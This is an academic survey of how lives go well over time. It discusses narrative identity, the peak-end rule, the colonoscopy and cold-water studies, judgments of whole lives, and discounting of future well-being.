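Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because while we are alive we aren't dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist to be badly off. Philosophers who date the harm disagree about when it occurs. Joel Feinberg places it before death, when the person has desires that her death will frustrate, and Bradley places it after death. Velleman gives it no date, because he thinks a person can care about her life as a whole, and that a premature death can spoil its story without making her worse off at any moment.

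Velleman thinks, however, that Epicurus was right about cows. If a cow can't care about its life as a whole, and its good moments don't add up to anything, death can't make its life story worse or deprive it of a greater total of good. There is also no moment at which being dead is bad for it, so a painless death doesn't harm it. Velleman thinks his view helps explain why people see killing animals as morally different from killing people, and he counts this in its favour. Bramble, by contrast, thinks that cats and dolphins have well-being and that all well-being is lifetime well-being. On his view, death can harm a cat by making its life worse than it would otherwise have been.

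One objection to Velleman is that a sequence of moments might be good for a cow that can't care about sequences, as long as it can care about the moments. He replies that we would need a rule for combining the moments, and nothing in the cow's point of view favours one rule over another. Even simple addition assumes that a second good moment is worth as much as the first. He may be right about exact amounts, but we don't need an exact rule to know that a month of pain is worse for a cow than a day of it.

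Velleman could say that the vet should prevent the pain because each day of it would be bad for the cow when it came, whether or not the days add up. By the same reasoning, each good day would be good for the cow when it came, and slaughter prevents those days. He would have to explain why the vet has a reason, for the cow's sake, to prevent the bad days, while the farmer has no such reason to allow the good ones. He might point out that the cow will be alive to benefit from relief but not to miss the good days, but this is Epicurus's argument, which Velleman rejects for people.

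Another objection uses Peter Railton's idea that what is good for someone depends on what an idealised version of her would want her actual self to desire. A cow clever enough to compare whole lives might prefer a long and pleasant one for its ordinary self. Velleman answers that the clever cow would know that its ordinary self can't desire such a life, and so would have no reason to want it to. This answer works only because Railton's idealised self chooses what the actual self should desire. If it chose what should happen to the ordinary cow, it could choose a long life.

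Newborn babies present a harder case, since they presumably can't think of themselves as lasting through time any more than cows can. Velleman requires only that a creature be able to care about something under some circumstances, and he could say that a baby meets this requirement because it will normally grow up to care about its life. But some babies have conditions that prevent them from ever developing this ability. His view seems to imply that an early death doesn't harm such a child, however many happy years she would have had.

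## Whether people need to see their lives as stories

Unlike Velleman's cow, human adults can think of their lives as wholes, but some report that they rarely do, and that their lives don't strike them as stories at all. It isn't obvious that they are missing anything, because a good story may be good for the person who lives it even if she never thinks of it as a story. On Kauppinen's view, for example, the effort Forwards Button puts into a successful school makes his life better even if he never reflects on how that effort led to the school's success.

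Many writers nevertheless think that the telling matters. They make three claims that are easy to run together.

1. People naturally experience their lives as stories.
2. People ought to see their lives as stories, because doing so is essential to living well.
3. A person's story about herself makes her one continuing person.

In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson rejects both the psychological claim that people naturally see their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they need to in order to live well. He points out that neither claim implies the other. The narrator of Sartre's novel *La nausée* thinks that everyone turns life into stories and that this is a fault, while Plutarch seems to have thought that some people don't do it naturally but need to. The claim that a life story makes someone the same person over time is also separate, since a story could do that and still make her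 miserable.

### A quest, a direction and an identity

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) did much to start the modern discussion. MacIntyre holds that we can't describe what people do without some kind of story. A woman filling in forms may be founding a school or avoiding her husband, and we can't tell which until we know what led up to it and what she is trying to achieve. He extends this point to whole lives, arguing that a life has the unity of a story that someone lives out, and that asking what is good for me means asking how best to live out that unity and complete it. He describes the story as a quest for the good, and says that a life as a whole succeeds or fails only as a quest does.

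This last step seems too narrow. Becca, Berg's tailor with many hobbies, isn't searching for anything, yet she seems to have found much that is worthwhile. MacIntyre also says that the good life is the life spent seeking the good life, so he might include Becca if she sometimes wonders what is worth doing. But then the quest doesn't need any particular plot, and it is hard to see what comparing lives to stories adds.

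Charles Taylor reaches a similar conclusion in *Sources of the Self* (1989). He argues that people can't help orienting themselves towards what they think good, so they have to work out where they stand in relation to it, and therefore which way their lives are going. He infers that they must understand their lives as an unfolding story, though he exempts trivial questions, such as where to go in the next five minutes. Strawson denies that knowing where one stands requires knowing where one's life is going, and he seems right. A woman can ask whether she is honest without asking whether she is more honest than she was at twenty. Even if she does make that comparison, she is hardly seeing her life as an unfolding story.

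In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman holds that a person creates her identity by forming an autobiographical story. In the strong version of this view, the story must have the form and logic of a conventional, linear narrative. Schechtman requires that the person be able to tell the story in a way that makes sense to others, and any part the person can't articulate is hers only to a lesser degree. The story must also fit the facts, so a man can't become a veteran of Waterloo by sincerely telling himself that he fought there.

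The requirement that a story fit the facts creates a difficulty, because we can check the man's story only if something else settles which past actions were his. Schechtman could answer that the facts concern a human being, an animal with one continuous life, and that the story settles which parts of that life are fully his own. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that nobody needs a story to go on existing. Someone without one would lack identity only in a richer sense, and we would still need to know why that richer identity is worth having.

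### People who do not feel that they were there

Strawson divides people by how they experience their own persistence. Diachronic people naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the more distant past and will be there in the more distant future. Episodic people don't feel this, although they know that they are the same human beings as before. Henry James, for example, wrote of one of his early books as the work of quite another person, without doubting that he had written it.

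Strawson considers himself Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat as he experienced it, with the water rushing up toward him, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self who now remembers it. His memory is respectable, and he thinks being Episodic has nothing to do with having a poor memory. He knows that his past shaped him and has some moral relevance for him now, but he is "completely uninterested" in what he has made of his life and cares only about how he is now.

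Strawson thinks that a Diachronic person sees her life as a story only if she also looks for a large-scale pattern in it, and perhaps arranges it as a storyteller would. Someone could feel that every event she remembers happened to her and still see no overall pattern in her life.

Strawson argues that Episodic people can live well because the past can shape people without their recalling it. Musicians' playing reflects their practice even if they have forgotten every session, and he thinks moral development can work in the same way. A patient in therapy may learn that a childhood event explains how she is now without feeling that she was the child it happened to, just as she might learn that a scar came from falling out of a pram. Friendship, he says, depends on how one is in the present. He cites Montaigne, who thought himself better at friendship than at anything else and claimed to have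 an extremely bad memory.

Montaigne's example supports Strawson less than it seems to. If poor memory has nothing to do with being Episodic, then Montaigne's complaints about his memory don't show that he was Episodic, only that a good friend can be forgetful. The rest of the evidence consists of Strawson's reports about himself, his classification of his parents and friends, and his reading of writers such as Stendhal and Virginia Woolf. He suspects that genes fix people's temperaments in these respects, but offers no data. Still, one person who flourishes without a story is enough to refute his opponents' claim that everyone needs one, and Strawson may well be such a person.

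He is less convincing when he guesses that looking for a story in one's life almost always does more harm than good. He accuses his opponents of generalising from their own case with misplaced confidence, and the same criticism applies to his guess.

Episodic people also test the theories of lifetime well-being discussed above. Velleman requires only that a person be able to care about her life as a whole, so he can say that the order of Strawson's good and bad years matters to Strawson's good, whether or not Strawson takes an interest in it. Frugé faces a harder problem because he thinks that a person's goods combine in whatever way she values. If Strawson has no attitude to his life as a whole, his good days, like those of Frugé's beetle, may never add up to a good life. Frugé might reply that Strawson has some practical concern for his future, which Strawson places at the low end of the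 normal range. If that concern leads him to give up a little now for more later, he values his goods in the simple additive way, as Frugé's cat does.

### What the replies leave standing

Some people will tell Strawson that he has an unconscious story about himself. He thinks this is false and calls the disagreement a stand-off. The dispute is hard to settle by argument, and his opponents would need to explain what an unconscious story does that an unconscious trait or habit doesn't.

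Hyvärinen, in *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, readily agrees that people have overstated the place of stories in identity, and recognises himself in the description of the Episodic person. But in *“Life as Narrative” Revisited* (2008) he defends part of the psychologist Jerome Bruner's account of stories and experience. Bruner holds that people interpret their experience as they have it, using forms from their culture, so there is no raw experience for a storyteller to distort afterwards. Hyvärinen concludes that Episodic people, like everyone else, can't avoid revising their pasts. He also objects that Strawson reserves the word "narrative" for conventional, continuous stories. If we count looser kinds, the Episodic style is just one end of a scale.

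Stretching the word like this protects the psychological claim but makes it much less interesting. Strawson had already remarked that if making coffee counts as a narrative because the steps have to be done in the right order, then it is trivial that we all live narratives. Bruner's point about interpretation may be true, but interpreting an experience isn't the same as fitting it into the story of a life. I can see a stranger's smile as a threat without any view about how my twenties led to my thirties. Hyvärinen also notes that Bruner is describing how people are, so even his strongest claim doesn't imply that anyone ought to live this way.

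Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson limits the narrative view of identity but offers no valid alternative to it. That matters to anyone looking for a theory of what unites a self over time, but Strawson doesn't have to supply one, since he thinks his own self doesn't extend over long periods and his life as a human being doesn't need a story to unite it. The more modest claims that remain are that many people understand themselves through stories and that some of them may need to, though how many is unclear. Battersby (2006), in *Narrativity, Self, and Self-Representation*, described narrative identity as virtually the standard view, whereas Hyvärinen thinks Strawson greatly exaggerated how widely scholars accept it. Agreement among scholars wouldn't tell us how most people experience their lives, however.

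### How stories can mislead

Even people who like to tell their life stories may get them wrong. All storytellers select and condense, and Strawson doesn't object to that, since a good historian does it without falsifying anything. He uses "revision" for something worse, which is changing the facts without noticing. People don't always revise to flatter themselves, and some revise to their own disadvantage. When John Dean testified about his conversations with Nixon at the Watergate hearings, he got people's basic positions right but much of what they said wrong, and Strawson sees no sign that vanity or guilt explains the errors. A person can have a life story without revising it, and Schechtman's requirement that the story fit the facts rules revision out. But that requirement is hard to apply to oneself, because people who revise can't tell that they are doing it.

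Strawson also cites research suggesting that every conscious recall of a past event alters the memory of it, and concludes that people who keep narrating themselves move further from the truth. But if the research is right, someone who often recalls disconnected scenes from her past would alter them too, because the changes come from recall rather than storytelling.

In *Stories and Selves*, Camp (2024) raises a different worry, about endings. A story differs from a list of events because its ending determines which events belong in it, how to describe them, and what they contributed. A woman's years of raising money for a school were groundwork if it opens when she is sixty, but they may have been a waste if it never does. So if a self is the main character in the story of a life, who she is now depends on how her life ends. Readers of a novel can trust that the author has planned an ending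 that will make sense of the early chapters. A person who doesn't believe in God or fate can't trust that anyone has planned hers, and Camp thinks the full meaning of her present doesn't exist yet, rather than merely being unknown to her.

A defender of narrative identity could reply that the relevant story is the one a person can truthfully tell now, even though she will have to revise it. Biographies of living people make sense although they stop at the time of writing. This reply weakens the argument that a person has no settled self before she dies, but it also means that her story's present meaning may change.

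This reply does not defeat the practical side of Camp's argument. A person has to act before she knows how her story ends, so she can use it to decide what to do only if she assumes an ending. An awkward meeting with a stranger may look like the start of a marriage if she thinks her life is a comedy, or like her ruin if she thinks it is a tragedy. A more specific ending gives her more guidance but makes her overlook more alternatives. If that ending becomes impossible, she may feel like a complete failure, as Marlon Brando's character does in *On the Waterfront* when he says he could have been a contender. Camp thinks relying on a story is especially dangerous after rape or war, when the event that wrecked someone's old story can become the centre of a new one, often one in which she blames herself.

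Camp doesn't want people to give up stories, only to stop treating them as the sole way of understanding themselves. She lists four other devices:

- labels, such as "mother" or "doctor"
- metaphors, such as "I am a snowplough"
- telling details, such as how someone folds her socks
- games, which let people try out ways of acting

None of these labels depends on how a life ends. She is a mother and a philosophy professor now, whatever happens later. She admits that labels can also trap people, and recommends trying on several playfully. She also borrows from Nietzsche the idea that we can shape our characters through daily work, as a sculptor shapes a block of stone. An Episodic person could do that, because it requires attention to how one is now, not a view of one's whole life.

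### Storytelling as part of a person's good

Rosati (2014) asks what thinking of our lives as stories adds to our good beyond what their other valuable features provide. A life can go well at particular moments without going well overall, so she concludes that our good must be more than an accumulation of good moments. She thinks that because people can reason, remember and imagine, their good depends on a larger view that brings the moments together in a narrative. The narrative connects events and explains why the meaning of a past event can change as the life goes on. It also lets people see their lives in ways that support their sense of worth as agents in charge of them.

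Rosati's starting point doesn't establish much by itself, because the additive view also allows for good moments in a bad life. If someone has one stage worth 5 and four worth −5, her life goes well for a while but totals −15. So the case for storytelling depends on what storytelling does for the person. In a note, Rosati adds that narrative relations, strictly speaking, hold between events as a narrative represents them, not between the events themselves. If that is right, Forwards Button's effort and success are causally linked whether or not anybody describes them, but they form a story only once somebody does. Kauppinen can accept this about the word "story" and still say that Button benefits from the causal links themselves.

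A sense of being in charge of one's life is plausibly a great good, but a person seems to have it at particular times, when she sees her life in that way, so an additive theorist can count it. Whether telling her story gives her that sense also depends on what has happened to her. Someone who has spent years in prison for a crime she didn't commit may find that the most accurate story of her life makes her feel less in control of it. Rosati could say that a good storyteller would find the choices she did make, and perhaps she would. Whether telling one's story helps is then an empirical question.

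### Life stories in psychology

The psychologist Dan McAdams has long studied the stories people tell about their lives, especially redemption sequences, in which someone overcomes adversity and changes for the better. *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, 2023), which McAdams co-wrote, examines a related pattern that the mythologist Joseph Campbell found in tales from many cultures. The researchers reduced it to seven elements: a protagonist, a change of circumstances, a quest, allies, challenges, a personal transformation and a legacy. Their first three studies were correlational, and the next two were experiments.

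| Study | Design | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionnaire | 592 Americans, representative sample | People who saw their lives as a Hero's Journey found them more meaningful (correlation 0.74) |
| 2 | Coders rated spoken life stories about three minutes long | 414 online workers | Stories closer to a Hero's Journey went with more meaning (correlation about 0.17) |
| 3 | Coders rated interviews of two to three hours | 60 late-midlife adults from the Chicago area | Redemption and Hero's Journey ratings each predicted flourishing |
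| 4 | Experiment: write about one's life as a Hero's Journey, or describe everyday things | 240 online workers | People saw their lives as more like a Hero's Journey (0.57 standard deviations) |
| 5 | Experiment with the same two tasks | 381 online workers | Life felt more meaningful (0.22 standard deviations) |

The correlation in Study 1 is very large, but part of it probably comes from asking similar questions twice. The Hero's Journey questionnaire includes the item "My life has a clear objective", and the measure of meaning includes one about having goals that keep one going. Rogers and colleagues found that a statistical model treating the two measures as separate fitted the answers better than one treating them as the same. They also controlled for nine related measures, including openness to experience, a personality trait. The questionnaire still predicted meaning, but adding it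 raised the share of the variation explained only from 59 to 63 per cent.

Study 2 is a better test of whether the story itself matters, because coders, rather than the participants, rated how heroic each life story was. The correlation between these ratings and meaning, calculated from the reported test statistic, is only about 0.17, so the ratings account for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in meaning. The coders had only a few minutes of speech to judge from, which may have hidden a stronger connection. But people who find their lives meaningful seem to describe them in grand terms on a questionnaire while telling stories only slightly more heroic than other people's.

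Study 3 used much richer stories, with transcripts of 5,000 to 26,000 words. Redemption sequences and Hero's Journey ratings each predicted flourishing. When Rogers and colleagues put both into one analysis, only the Hero's Journey remained a significant predictor (p = 0.016, against p = 0.092 for redemption). This is thin evidence that the wider pattern matters more, because the study had only 60 people and the coders' Hero's Journey ratings agreed poorly (a correlation of 0.35). The measure of flourishing also included commitment to future generations, which overlaps with the "legacy" element of the Hero's Journey.

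None of these three studies can show that a good story improves a life, because people whose lives go well have better material for a good story. The experiments address this problem. In Study 5, participants rated how meaningful their lives were and came back a day later. Half of them, chosen at random, then answered prompts about the seven elements and described how they might see themselves as a hero on an epic journey. The others described things such as two noticeable items in their homes. Afterwards the average rating of meaning was 5.14 in the first group and 4.83 in the second. A randomly chosen person from the first group would report more meaning than one from the second about 56 per cent of the time. Flourishing rose by a similar amount, 0.26 standard deviations.

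So a short writing task can cause a small increase in how meaningful life feels. This is a finding about momentary well-being, since people in Study 5 reported how meaningful their lives felt "right now", just after writing. It doesn't show that their lives as a whole went better, or that the increase lasted. The comparison with household objects also leaves it unclear whether the heroic form helped or whether any serious reflection on one's life would have had the same effect. Rogers and colleagues credit both the reflection and the way the story connects its elements. If a familiar form is what helps, other forms might work too. The John Templeton Foundation's *Your Hero’s Journey* raises the possibility that a Russian reader with a traumatic past might find more meaning in seeing it as a tragedy, and quotes Rogers and McAdams as saying such questions are ripe for study.

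Another experiment bears on the worry that stories mislead. People who had rewritten their lives as a Hero's Journey also saw more meaning in strings of letters. In Study 1, those who scored higher on the questionnaire were more likely to believe in the paranormal, and Rogers and colleagues attribute this to strong imaginations. Rewriting their lives may help people notice real connections in them, but it may also make people more likely to see connections in general, including ones that aren't there. This should trouble Schechtman and Kauppinen, who both think that the connections have to be real, though it needn't trouble a hedonist if the feeling is pleasant.

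The experiments also can't show whether everyone needs a story. In Study 5, the exercise worked about equally well whether or not people had found their lives meaningful beforehand, but the study didn't measure whether they were Episodic. Even with an average gain of a fifth of a standard deviation, many people may have gained nothing, and a few may have found the exercise false or unpleasant, as Strawson would expect to.

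## How people judge past episodes and whole lives

Psychologists have found that people's judgments of past experiences differ in predictable ways from what they reported at the time. This matters to philosophers because much of their evidence about the shape of a life consists of similar judgments. If people prefer lives that improve and end well only because of how they look back on things, the preference may be a mistake, and a life's well-being may simply be the sum of its well-being at each moment.

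### Experienced and remembered utility

Economists usually infer the utility of an outcome from people's choices. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) return to an older meaning of utility as pleasure and pain. They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good for him, but his gasp of pain shows that one is worse.

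Researchers can measure this experienced utility in two ways. A person can report how she feels at each moment, and the area under the curve of her reports is the total utility of the episode. Or she can rate the whole episode afterwards, which gives its remembered utility. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) explain the case for adding up moments with a series of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, the total suffering is the sum of the pain of each one.

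Kahneman and colleagues derive the total from a few axioms. The crucial one is that replacing part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. Velleman would deny this about lives, but Kahneman and colleagues think it is reasonable for feelings, because the effect of a morning's tennis on an afternoon walk already shows up in how the walk feels. They apply their theory only where someone has decided that feelings are what counts, so it can't refute a holist who thinks a good life depends on more than feelings.

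The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later described the two measures as the points of view of an "experiencing self" and a "remembering self". Both terms refer to the same person, first living through something and then looking back on it. *Living, and Thinking About It* describes the remembering self's preferences as sometimes "misguided". But Kahneman eventually came to think that people's satisfaction with their lives matters more than how they feel from moment to moment.

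### The peak-end rule

People's ratings of past episodes roughly follow a simple formula:

remembered utility = (peak + end) / 2

In the peak-end rule, the peak is the most intense moment of an episode, and the end is how the person felt at or near its close. The rule leaves out how long the episode lasted. People also tend to overlook duration when they judge past episodes, and psychologists call this duration neglect.

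In one of the first tests of the peak-end rule, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short films without plots. Some were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and others were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had versions of about 45 seconds and about two minutes, and viewers moved a knob to show how they felt while watching. The average of the peak and final knob readings correlated at 0.77 with viewers' later ratings of the pleasant films and at 0.69 with their ratings of the unpleasant ones. Once that average was taken into account, the length of the film made almost no difference to the ratings.

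Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain if it ended more mildly. Thirty-two male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters secretly warmed the water by about one degree. The water still hurt, but for most of them it hurt less. Half the students did the long trial first. When asked to choose a trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

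The change in pain explains much of the preference for the long trial. Among the 21 students whose pain clearly fell at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. For the 21, the average pain was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90, on a scale from 0 to 14.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 510 | 703.5 |
| Peak | 8.5 | 8.5 |
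| End | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The long trial contains 38 per cent more pain, but the rule predicts that people will remember it as about a quarter less bad. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge. After comparing the durations, one of them said, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water. Their judgment requires only what they call temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to the end of an episode can't make it better, which is weaker than the additive view. Many holists would accept this principle for a hand in cold water but might not accept it for a whole life, since on both improvementism and the End of Life view, a mildly bad final stage can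 make a terrible life better.

### A gentler end to a medical procedure

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked patients in Toronto to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and to rate the whole procedure afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between the later rating and the peak-end average, which is the mean of the worst pain and the pain at the end. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13, but duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with the later rating.

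In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure in a randomized trial with 682 people. For half the patients, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what came before. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

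| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Later returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The peak-end rule predicts ratings of 5.3 and 4.85, so it gets the size of the improvement about right. Multiplying average pain by length gives totals of about 99 and 97. The trial therefore shows that a gentler end can improve a memory when total pain is about the same, but it isn't a second case of people preferring more pain to less.

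The unadjusted difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' earlier colonoscopies, the reasons for the procedure and what the doctors found. The odds of returning were then 41 per cent higher, with a confidence interval from 2 to 96 per cent.

An additive theorist could still approve of the extra minute. A less unpleasant memory is a benefit, and a patient who returns may have a cancer caught early, so a little more pain now could increase the patient's total well-being. The choice is harder when the only benefit is the memory. Kahneman and his co-authors on the cold-water experiment expected that few patients would accept extra pain for a better memory if a doctor described the option to them. Yet patients who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one, and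 we usually trust experience over description. The researchers left open which preference should count.

### How well the rule holds up

In the meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the peak-end effect was large and held up across the conditions they compared. It was also stronger than the effect of an episode's duration, beginning or least intense moment.

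In the colonoscopy trial, average pain over the whole procedure predicted remembered discomfort better (0.56) than either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone, while duration hardly predicted it (0.10). Patients seem to have had a fair idea of how intense the pain generally was, not just at its peak and end, but to have neglected how long it lasted.

The early studies also covered a narrow range of experiences. As Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out, they used short episodes in which people were passive, and none mixed pleasure with pain. Careers and marriages usually last for years, require people to act, and mix the two. Duration may matter more when an episode lasts much longer or shorter than people expect. In some cases the beginning may dominate, or the ending may cancel the effect of the peak, as when weeks of hope end in disappointment.

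### The James Dean effect

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked whether people judge whole lives the way they judge past episodes. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some additional, mildly pleasant years. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at twenty-four. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable with some additional, moderately bad years than without them. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

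LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes one of the lives, that of Jen, who never marries or has children, is extremely happy, and dies instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some participants read that she died at 30 and others at 60, and this made no difference to their ratings of her total happiness. Adding five more years in which she was still happy, but less so, lowered the ratings substantially.

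We can apply the peak-end rule to the Buttons in the same way.

| Life | Sum | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards Button | 52 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Backwards Button | 52 | 10.4 | 11 |
| Forwards Button with a sixth stage worth 1 | 53 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| Forwards Button's old age alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The rule favours the rising life and makes the sixth stage look disastrous. It also implies that the first 32 units of Forwards Button's life contributed nothing, which is duration neglect on a large scale.

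Averaging would explain most of what Diener and his co-authors found, including the Solzhenitsyn effect, since moderately bad years raise the average of a terrible life. But an average doesn't depend on when the years occur, and they found that milder years had less effect in the middle of a life than at the end. Their participants seem to have judged each life by how good it typically was, giving extra weight to how it ended.

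### Whether the preference is a mistake

These results suggest a debunking argument. People prefer the longer cold-water trial because they judge it by a few selected moments. They seem to judge lives the same way, so their preference for lives that improve over time and for good endings may have the same cause and be no better as evidence of value. In *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence*, Trout discusses this research alongside Velleman's work. He says that diaries record our current experience accurately, but that our unreliable memories are what predict our choices.

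Memory can't be the whole problem, though. In a study by Varey and Kahneman, people judged someone else's discomfort from a list of ratings made every five minutes. They thought that 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second list only adds five more unpleasant minutes to the first. They had the ratings in front of them, so they didn't have to remember anything. Doctors who watched the colonoscopies also neglected duration when they rated their patients' pain. The fault seems to lie in how people sum up a series.

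Comparing the trials directly corrects the cold-water mistake. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people who see descriptions of a short and a long trial together almost always choose the one with less pain. Velleman also presents his two lives side by side and tells the reader that their totals are equal, yet many people still prefer the rising one. So direct comparison doesn't remove this preference as it does the cold-water mistake. A debunker can reply that comparison corrects that mistake only because the long trial visibly contains the short one. Nothing about Velleman's two lives makes it equally obvious that order doesn't matter, if indeed it doesn't.

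Ratings of Jen's life give little support to the opposite interpretation, that people who rate lives this way are responding to something a sum leaves out. Five slightly happy years can't reduce the total happiness someone has experienced, and thirty extra years of extreme happiness must increase it. People who get both of these wrong aren't reliable judges of the value of endings. Fletcher might say that they were rating how good Jen's life was rather than its total happiness, and that it was better for ending at its height. But then they should also have judged it better for her to die at 60 than at 30.

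In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) had 68 students rate short life stories from 0 to 100, some with endings the person couldn't experience. In one story, Alex discovers a drug at 35 and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. In another version, people learn after his death that the drug has done more harm than good. José, a political activist, spends forty years in a terrible prison and dies there. In the other version of his story, his country later honours him as a hero.

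| | Goodness of life | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Alex, up to his death | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| Alex, discredited afterwards | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| José, up to his death | 24.6 | 30.0 |
| José, honoured afterwards | 46.1 | 38.8 |

The change in the goodness ratings makes sense if people think the success of someone's life work affects how well his life went. The change in the happiness ratings is hard to justify, because Alex felt the same in both versions. Rozin and Stellar suggest that readers' general impression of the story may influence their answers to every question about it, or that readers may unthinkingly assume Alex knew what happened later. The happiness ratings moved a little less than half as far as the goodness ratings. If the same confusion affected both, it might explain much of the change in goodness, but probably not all.

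A second group of 38 rated how interesting a book or film each life would make. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with how good the lives seemed, so the students weren't simply rewarding a good plot. José's story, with its posthumous triumph, was rated the most interesting but had the second-lowest rating as a life.

### Endings that nobody remembers

Suppose the man with the toasters has to go through one of the cold-water trials. He will forget either one, so the extra 30 seconds can't give him a better memory and would only hurt him. We should choose the short trial for him. If the gentler ending was good for the students, it was only because of how they would remember it.

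Pain may matter even if it is forgotten. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman considers an anaesthetic that leaves the patient in pain throughout an operation but removes all memory of it, and asks whether you would pity yourself. Some people may not. But a surgeon who used it to save money on painkillers would be harming his patients, which would not be true if only remembered utility mattered.

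People don't remember their own deaths, so if good endings are valuable because of the memories they leave, a good ending should matter least in the last hours of a life. A debunker can say that people learn to care about endings from holidays and dental appointments, then apply the habit to death, the one case where the reason for it is absent. Fletcher could point to his example of the two vets, since the dogs remember none of the pain, but the owner's memories make that case hard to judge.

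The debunking argument is therefore a fairly serious threat to views that give value to a good ending or a rising slope as such. It is much weaker against Velleman's example of the politician who wins either an election or the lottery. Both versions of his life have the same five stages, and so the same peak and end. The peak-end rule gives each of them 20, so it can't explain why people prefer the election victory. The preference might still come from a general good impression of a man who earned his success, like the one that seems to have affected the ratings of Alex's happiness.

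## Discounting one's own future

People have to plan the rest of their lives as well as judge what has already happened. If the young woman on Forwards Button's path gave up 5 units in old age for 4 now, whether she was making a mistake would depend partly on why she wanted the 4.

### Good reasons to want things sooner

Most people would rather have $100 now than $100 in a year. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, lists three sensible reasons for this. They could invest the money and have more than $100 by then. They may be richer in a year, so an extra $100 will matter less to them. And something may go wrong in the meantime; they might even die.

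None of these reasons applies to well-being that a person is certain to get. Nobody can invest well-being to earn interest, and each additional unit of it is by definition worth the same. Someone who still prefers the earlier of two equal and certain amounts of well-being has a pure time preference.

If a young woman chooses 4 units of well-being now over 5 in old age, we can't tell from that choice alone whether she cares less about her old age. If there is a one in five chance that she will die before then, the 5 units are worth only 4 to her in expectation, and she has no reason to wait. If the risk is greater, she should take the 4 now, even if she cares as much about her old age as about this year. Fading enjoyment could also explain her choice. If the 5 units were supposed to come from travelling, but travel will exhaust her at seventy, we should have given the trip a smaller number.

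Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, points out that equal concern for every part of a life can favour later years. If a person will be better at turning money into happiness in middle age, she should save some of it until then. He also distinguishes what the facts give a person reason to do from what is reasonable given her beliefs. Suppose she takes a smaller benefit now instead of a larger one later because she has a 30 per cent risk of dying young, and then lives to ninety. Her choice was reasonable on her evidence, although the facts favoured waiting. Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a benefit gives no reason in itself to care more or less about it. Brink treats it mainly as a claim about the reasons that the facts give.

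The Victorian economist W. S. Jevons put these factors into a rule, which Callender explains in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* with the example of dividing two pieces of cake between today and tomorrow. One gets the most out of the cake by dividing it so that v × p × q is the same for each day, where v is the value of a little more cake on that day, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the weight given to that day's pleasure merely because of when it comes. Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would consider v and p but set q at 1. Someone with a pure time preference sets q lower for later days.

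### The discounted-utility formula

In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson gave q the form that economists still use. If u(t) is the utility a person gets t years from now, the present value of a series of outcomes is

U = u(0) + d × u(1) + d² × u(2) + … + dⁿ × u(n)

where d = 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ is the yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent, d is about 0.97, which seems close to equal concern. But the reductions compound, and a benefit forty years off counts for only (1/1.03)⁴⁰, or about 0.31, of what it would count for today.

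| Years until the benefit | Weight at 1% | Weight at 3% | Weight at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

If the young woman's old age is forty years away and she discounts it at 3 per cent a year, the 5 units count for only about 1.5, so she takes the 4. She would turn down the 4 only if doing so gained her more than 13 units in old age. She would take the 4 even at a rate of 0.6 per cent.

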